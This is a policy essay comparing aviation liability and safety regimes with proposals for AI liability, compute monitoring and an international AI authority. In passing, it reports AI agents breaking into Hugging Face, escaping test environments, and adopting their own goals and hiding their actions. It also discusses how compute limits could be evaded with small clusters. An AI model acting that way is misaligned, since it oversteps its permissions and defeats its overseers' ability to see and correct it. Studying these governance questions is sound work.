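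US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. People may speak more openly if the investigator is not preparing a case against them. Victims can still sue the company involved, and prosecutors can still charge it. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

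Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify.

The Lion Air case shows why near misses matter. The day before the crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

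OpenAI had similar warnings before the Hugging Face breach. An AI reporting system could give engineers a protected way to report such warnings before an accident. It should let victims obtain the underlying facts, because a victim such as Hugging Face could hardly prove negligence without them.

Flying has become much safer over the past half century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold improvement.

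Safety rules and investigations probably contributed, but so did more reliable engines, collision warnings, flight simulators and better weather forecasts. Many of these changes overlapped, and some were responses to investigations or regulation. The totals aren't enough to separate their effects, let alone isolate the effect of liability. The safest period also includes both MAX crashes, so the average can be good even when one design is dangerous.

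### What an airline owes its passengers

The *Montreal Convention 1999* sets two liability rules for passengers' death or bodily injury in accidents on board international flights or while getting on or off. Up to a limit, the airline must pay proven damages even if it was not negligent. Above the limit, it must also pay unless it proves that the damage was not due to its negligence, or was due solely to someone else's.

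Since 28 December 2024 the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on a basket of currencies. That was about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

If a passenger suffers $1 million of proven losses in a crash, the airline owes the first $202,500 whether or not it was careless. It must also pay the other $797,500 unless it proves one of the two defences. If the passenger's own carelessness contributed to the injury, a court can reduce either part.

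Passengers can therefore recover more than the limit. They get compensation up to the limit without a dispute over fault, and for larger claims the airline, which has the maintenance records and employs the pilots, must prove that it was careful. Some critics of strict liability would put the same burden on AI developers. ICAO reviews the limit for inflation every five years, and the limit has risen by about half from the original 100,000 units.

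Passengers can sue the manufacturer separately under national law. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash. Under the nuclear rule of legal channelling, a supplier such as Boeing would not have had to compensate the victims.

### Damage on the ground

The economic case for strict liability is stronger for people on the ground than for passengers, because people on the ground never chose the airline. In 1922 the US commission that drafts model state laws proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for all damage on the ground, and 23 states adopted its act. By 1943 the commission considered the act obsolete and withdrew it.

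In *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol* (1967), the New York Supreme Court noted a tendency to reserve strict liability for inherently hazardous flights, such as tests of experimental aircraft. Justice Callow wrote for the majority of Washington State's highest court that by 1987 only six states still imposed strict liability for ground damage, and only on owners.

In that case, a pilot flying an aircraft with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel over Seattle and landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. The trial court held the pilot and the aircraft's owner strictly liable, but the higher court decided that Crosby had to prove negligence.

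The majority applied the test for abnormally dangerous activities and found that flying was common, valuable and appropriate over cities. It also reasoned that extensive regulation and better technology let careful people reduce the risk enough. The majority declined to follow a separate section of the Second Restatement that imposed strict liability for ground damage. It rejected strict liability even for test flights, partly because federal rules governed them.

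The dissent in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* saw persuasive policy reasons for making the pilot and owner compensate "a wholly innocent person on the ground". The facts support this view, because the pilot and owner blamed a valve made by another company, and Crosby might have had to investigate an aircraft's fuel system to recover about $3,200. A court could infer carelessness from the accident, but the defendants could still contest it. Under strict liability, they would have paid Crosby and argued about the valve among themselves.

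US courts could treat AI the same way once most people use it. An AI authority might speed up this change, because developers could cite its rules as evidence that reasonable care is enough to control the danger. A legislature that wants both an authority and strict liability should therefore write the liability rule into the statute. Courts had decades of experience with aircraft before they relaxed the rule, but they have no comparable experience with frontier AI.

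Other countries kept strict liability after flying became ordinary. Shan's *Aviation Insurance under the Modernization of Rome Convention 1952* lists Britain, Germany, France and Switzerland. Their airlines have flourished under it, but damage on the ground is a small part of an airline's costs. Harm to outsiders could be a much larger cost for AI developers.

### Why few countries joined the Rome Convention

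Governments tried to create an international rule for ground damage in the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), usually called the Rome Convention. They wanted to compensate victims without hindering international aviation. The operator of a foreign aircraft is strictly liable, but only up to a cap that depends on the aircraft's weight. A separate limit, which Shan converts to about $40,000, applies to each person killed or injured. Victims can recover more only if the operator or its staff caused the damage deliberately.

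ICAO lists 51 parties to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*. In the early 2000s, Italy and Russia were the only G8 members that had ratified it, according to Mondaq's *The Rome Convention Re-visited*. Many countries already gave victims better protection. Britain, for example, had strict liability without a cap, so joining would have reduced what some victims could recover.

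A 2009 replacement is more generous. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the General Risks Convention* explains that operators would be strictly liable up to a limit between 750,000 and 700 million special drawing rights, depending on the aircraft's weight. Above that limit, they would be liable unless they proved that they weren't negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. The treaty needs 35 ratifications or accessions to take effect, but ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009) lists only 12.

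Without waiting for a treaty, the European Union required aircraft to be insured for harm to third parties. Since 2005, the largest aircraft flying to, from or over its territory have needed 700 million special drawing rights of cover, or about $930 million at the 2024 rate used above. Governments can refuse landing rights to a foreign airline that doesn't comply, and Shan found few reported violations. An AI insurance requirement could likewise apply to every developer that sells in a large market.

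### The 1994 law on old light aircraft

American manufacturers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for much of their decline. They delivered about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986. Many of the lawsuits concerned aircraft that had flown for decades, under several owners.

In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most claims against manufacturers over accidents that happen more than 18 years after an aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. Victims can still sue if the manufacturer concealed a relevant danger from the FAA or if they were not on board.

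Cessna resumed production, and deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000. But the economy was also growing strongly in the 1990s, and output never returned to its 1970s level. The recovery is therefore consistent with the manufacturers' complaint but doesn't show how much of the decline lawsuits caused.

Better evidence about safety comes from Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), who found that an aircraft's chance of an accident fell by about 14 percent when it reached 18 years of age. They concluded that owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer rely on claims against the manufacturer.

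This fits Shavell's point that victims' own precautions matter. A pilot can inspect the fuel or cancel a flight in bad weather, but a hospital can do little to make a stranger's AI agent safer. The study therefore supports limiting claims by experienced AI users much more than limiting claims by outsiders, whom the 1994 law also protects.

### International standards and national enforcement

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which created ICAO, has 193 parties. ICAO sets international standards, and each country puts them into national law or notifies ICAO that its rules differ. If a country certifies an aircraft under rules that meet the minimum standards, other members must normally recognise the certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have to start certification again in every country.

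ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Countries enforce ICAO's standards by controlling access to their airports and airspace. The European Union banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The United States also assesses foreign regulators and can stop airlines from adding US routes if their home regulator falls short.

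Recognising other countries' certificates saves work, but it can spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Governments need the power to act for themselves when new evidence appears, as China, the European Union and Canada did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did.

Some proposals would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions for AI in a similar way. Enforcement would be harder than in aviation, because a country can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but people can use a foreign model over the internet or copy its weights.

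### What carries over to AI

The FAA certifies a fixed aircraft design, and the manufacturer must then make sure that every aircraft it builds matches that design. Ensuring that copies match is easy for AI, since copies of a model's weights are identical. Approving a design is much harder because models and their uses keep changing, which also makes it hard to approve AI the way regulators approve drugs.

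Engineers also need to know how a system can fail before they can calculate the risk. The calculation for two sensors works only if they fail independently. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so using one to check the other would reduce the risk far less than a second independent sensor does. A numerical standard like the FAA's would therefore make estimates of AI risk look more precise than they are.

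*Catastrophic Liability* recommends applying aviation's documentation rules to AI. Under the software standard DO-178C, companies keep records throughout a program's development so that regulators can audit it. The paper argues that such rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. AI developers can record their training methods, tests and release decisions, but they can't trace most of a model's behaviour to particular instructions in its code. The records would be more useful for showing what a company knew than for proving that its model was safe.

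Approval in stages is easier to apply to AI. US rules once generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met stricter reliability requirements. An AI authority could similarly allow an agent to work first on an isolated network, then for selected customers, and later for the public. It could withdraw the wider permission after a serious incident.

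A good record in an early stage would be weak evidence about very rare failures, since the MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. It would be even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist's first attempt to make a biological weapon. The authority would still need separate tests for those dangers before each stage.

AI developers could adopt incident reporting sooner than any other part of aviation safety, because it doesn't require anyone to predict every failure in advance. To be useful, the reports must reach other developers quickly. A company that learns how a competitor's agent escaped its test environment can check its own for the same flaw that week.

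## How an international AI authority would work

When an AI agent escapes from a test in one country, developers in other countries need to know, but no international body is responsible for telling them. The agent may also damage a hospital in a country whose government had no say in how the developer tested it. Proposals for an international AI authority address both problems, but they would give the authority very different powers.

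An advisory body needs only experts and a budget. A body that sets standards needs governments to agree on a text, and one that inspects needs access to private laboratories. A body that restricts development must be able to stop a company or make the company's government do so. By December 2026, governments had built much more capacity to advise than to set standards, inspect or restrict development.

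| Function | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | A UN scientific panel and a UN forum for governments | Wider access to companies' evidence |
| Setting standards | Voluntary technical standards, and binding rules inside the EU | Worldwide standards for measuring capabilities and classifying incidents |
| Inspecting | National institutes that test models, mostly by agreement, and the EU AI Office | A world agency with a right to enter laboratories and data centres |
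| Restricting development | National governments, and the European Commission within the EU market | A treaty limit on training or research |

The European Commission comes closest to being an international AI authority, because its powers over general-purpose models apply in 27 countries. But those countries already shared a court, a budget and a single market. The Commission can remove a model from that market but can't stop a company in California from training one.

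### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from all regions and first met in March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

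The panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, followed on 21 September. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, though it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

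Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want the panel's assessments to take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure. Adding inspections to the panel's work would probably increase that pressure, because an unwelcome finding could then cost a country's companies a lot of money.

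On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a separate body founded by China and based in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the members and places the organisation outside the UN system.

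Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. This aim is too general to bind anyone, and WAICO would probably need a further agreement before it could inspect a developer. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not joined.

### What governments said in autumn 2026

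AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI.

France, which chaired the meeting, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said each state should decide its own controls, Xinhua reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China doesn't oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

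The experts and executives who addressed the Council mostly asked for common standards and better information. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested systems that would let states assess frontier models.

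Later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither country has to open its laboratories to use the channel. But it works only if a government knows about an incident and chooses to report it, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

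Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

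The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not limit which AI models companies may train.

### OpenAI's inspection agency

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing power, the agency could inspect it, require audits and test whether it met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely the developer deployed its model and set the level of security around the model.

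Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and countries could adopt them later. National governments would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, notes that the UN Secretary-General also supported an agency of this kind. OpenAI's short proposal did not explain what would happen if a country kept the inspectors out.

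### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and co-authors tried to solve that problem later in 2023 in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. The scheme has four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
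2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation audits the country's supervision and certifies the country if it is good enough.
4. Members refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and can refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

A carmaker in an uncertified country could lose its export markets because its cars contain AI, so it would have good reason to press its government to comply. The organisation would not need to send inspectors into the carmaker's offices.

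The threat of losing a certificate works best against small countries. If the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to give up much American software or ignore their own rule against importing it. Trager and co-authors also leave out military AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

### ControlAI's linked regulators

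The advocacy group ControlAI would start with national regulators and connect them through an international one. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take just over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover data centres that are too small to train a frontier model quickly. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

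The regulator could also ban dangerous capabilities in models below the computing threshold. ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would outlaw much of what frontier developers already do.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes an international commission that would set limits on computing power and lower them as algorithms improved. National regulators would enforce the limits, and a tribunal would settle disputes. A country could set up a national regulator on its own, but a company might then move its training to a country without one.

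### MIRI's treaty

The strictest of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other countries.

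The treaty would forbid any new training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is 1 percent of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would rule out a new model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but people could keep using existing models.

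The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. In approved training runs, developers could use only methods the coalition had already accepted.

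If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would first impose export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, so they propose starting with measures that make AI development more transparent and build confidence between governments.

### What inspectors could count

Advanced AI chips are specialised and expensive, and few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. Finding chips that companies already own would be harder. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

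The size of a training run determines how easily inspectors could find it. The table gives rough figures for a 90-day run, assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Operations | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 10^24 | About 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 2 | 3 kilowatts |

An 18-megawatt data centre shows up in electricity records and probably in satellite pictures, but 130 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. The MIRI treaty would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as the Nvidia H100 outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, but a week to reach 10^22.

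Inspectors would also have to find out how companies were using their chips, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. At first, this would require regular physical access to the chips. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to report their use, and inspectors could then visit less often.

Better algorithms gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 a little over four years from now. The 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week instead of two years, without anyone's approval.

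Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. A new method that needed far less computing power might leave inspectors little time to react.

If governments kept lowering the threshold, they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research. Kaplan's evidence about algorithms strengthens this argument. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a more efficient training method may help a cancer researcher as much as somebody building superintelligence.

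### When the victim is in another country

Even a powerful authority would fail to prevent some accidents, and foreign victims would still need compensation. Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company destroys the records of a hospital in Nairobi, and the hospital loses $3 million.

The hospital could sue in Kenya, where the damage occurred, or try to sue in the United States. American courts sometimes dismiss such cases. In 1984, gas from a plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. A federal judge in New York ruled that Indian courts should hear the claims. India had asked for more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million.

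Courts also have to choose which country's law to apply, and they often choose the law of the place where the damage occurred. So a new strict liability rule in California might not help the hospital even if a California court heard its case.

If the hospital won in Kenya but the company had no property there, the hospital would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The United States has signed but not ratified a 2019 treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, so whether the court enforced it would depend mainly on state law.

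The case against Chevron, an American oil company, shows how hard it can be to collect damages. In 2013, Ecuador's highest court upheld an award of about $9.5 billion against Chevron for pollution, but the company had almost nothing in Ecuador for the victims to seize. An American judge then barred them from collecting in the United States, after finding that their lawyers had won the case through bribery and fraud. Reviewing foreign judgments in this way protects companies from corrupt ones, but it also means that an honest claimant may have to win in a second country's courts.

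A government that operates an AI agent can often claim state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally don't hear cases against another country. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by an American in Maryland who alleged that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer. US law lets people sue foreign states for some injuries in the United States, but the court held that the whole wrong must take place there. A government whose agent attacked a hospital in Ohio from abroad could likewise argue that part of the wrong took place outside the United States.

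Tran examined these gaps in January 2026 and sorted cross-border AI harms by complexity and urgency. Private insurance may be enough when the victim is easy to identify, as when ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal and he considered suing OpenAI. An attack on infrastructure in several countries requires governments to act together immediately, as they do through the International Monetary Fund in a financial crisis. Governments tend to put off responding to slow damage, such as a decline in the reliability of public information, because they face no deadline.

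For individual injuries, Tran points to the international programmes that paid people harmed by COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and the programmes covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. Tran's doubts about underwriting a private technology with public money would apply to a similar fund for AI, though less strongly if a government deploys the AI or helps to develop it. Having developers pay for the fund would address much of this objection.

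The paper doesn't propose a particular institution, because Tran sees little chance that rival governments will agree on binding liability rules.

### The satellite that fell on Canada

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay if an object it launched causes damage on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The same applies if a private company launched the object from the state's territory. If two states launch an object together, a victim's government can demand the full amount from either.

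The victim's government makes the claim through diplomats, normally within a year. It doesn't have to go to court first, and the other government can't plead immunity against the claim. If the two governments haven't settled within a year of the claim, either can demand a three-member commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to that.

Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell on northern Canada on 24 January 1978. Radioactive debris landed across a huge, thinly populated area, and Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing it. Canada claimed about C$6 million under the convention and general international law. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

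Canada recovered half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs, more than three years after the crash. Its claim was difficult partly because the convention covers death, injury and damage to property but does not mention clean-up costs. The settlement did not resolve whether future claims could include them. Hugging Face would have a similar problem in a negligence suit over the cost of investigating its breach.

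Under an AI version of the convention, Kenya would claim the hospital's $3 million from the United States, which could recover the money from the developer. The hospital would not need to find a court with jurisdiction or enforce a foreign judgment. However, its claim would depend on whether Kenya was willing to confront a powerful partner over $3 million.

State liability would also give governments a reason to supervise developers. The United States already requires private rocket companies to get a licence and carry up to $500 million of cover for harm to outsiders, which protects the government as well as the victims.

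It was clear which state had launched Cosmos 954, the Soviet satellite that broke up over Canada in 1978. Responsibility for an AI agent could be harder to assign, because the agent might use a model trained in the United States, run on a server in Ireland and take instructions from a customer in Brazil. A treaty could make the developer's home state and the state where the agent runs jointly liable, as space law does for states that launch an object together. It would be harder to persuade a state to accept liability for every foreign copy of a model whose weights one of its companies had published.

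A treaty also binds only the countries that join it. The United States and China would probably pay compensation more often than they received it, so they have little reason to join. Other countries could still protect their citizens by requiring foreign developers to carry insurance before entering their markets, as the EU does with airlines. If Kenya also required the insurer to hold assets in Kenya, the Nairobi hospital could collect there.

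### Sovereignty

The American government's objection is partly about who should make decisions and partly about growth. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued in June 2026 that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity, and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead of global rules.

Countries accept limits on their own freedom in every treaty they sign, in order to limit what other countries can do to them. A country without such a treaty still lacks full control. Australia could not stop an American company's agent from getting into a government health database, and Britain had no say when US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The certification scheme best answers the objection about national control, because each country would still write and enforce its own laws.

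This reply doesn't work for the part of the MIRI treaty that would let members disrupt projects in countries that never joined. Those countries would have good reason to call such disruption coercion, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

### Concentrated power

An authoritarian government would be tempted to take over an agency that controls the world's AI chips. The MIRI treaty would start with a council of only two countries and let them track scientists. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued at the launch of WAICO that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

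Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead is more dangerous, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit the agency's powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to avoid a danger that may never arise. A treaty that expired every five years unless members renewed it would reduce the risk of permanent control, though a country could wait for the restrictions to end.

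### Rivalry between the United States and China

A country that stops alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped, each could gain an advantage by cheating. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments still disagree about AI chips and export controls, and that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the November summit.

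Rivals have signed arms treaties when each could check what the other was doing. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their bases. Inspectors can count missiles much more reliably than they can detect a better training algorithm, so this precedent supports limits on large data centres more than limits on research.

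Rivalry is a much weaker objection to sharing warnings than to allowing inspections. If an American AI agent escapes and attacks a Chinese power station, both governments will want to establish quickly that it was an accident. The incident channel could help them do so even if neither trusts the other enough to allow inspections.
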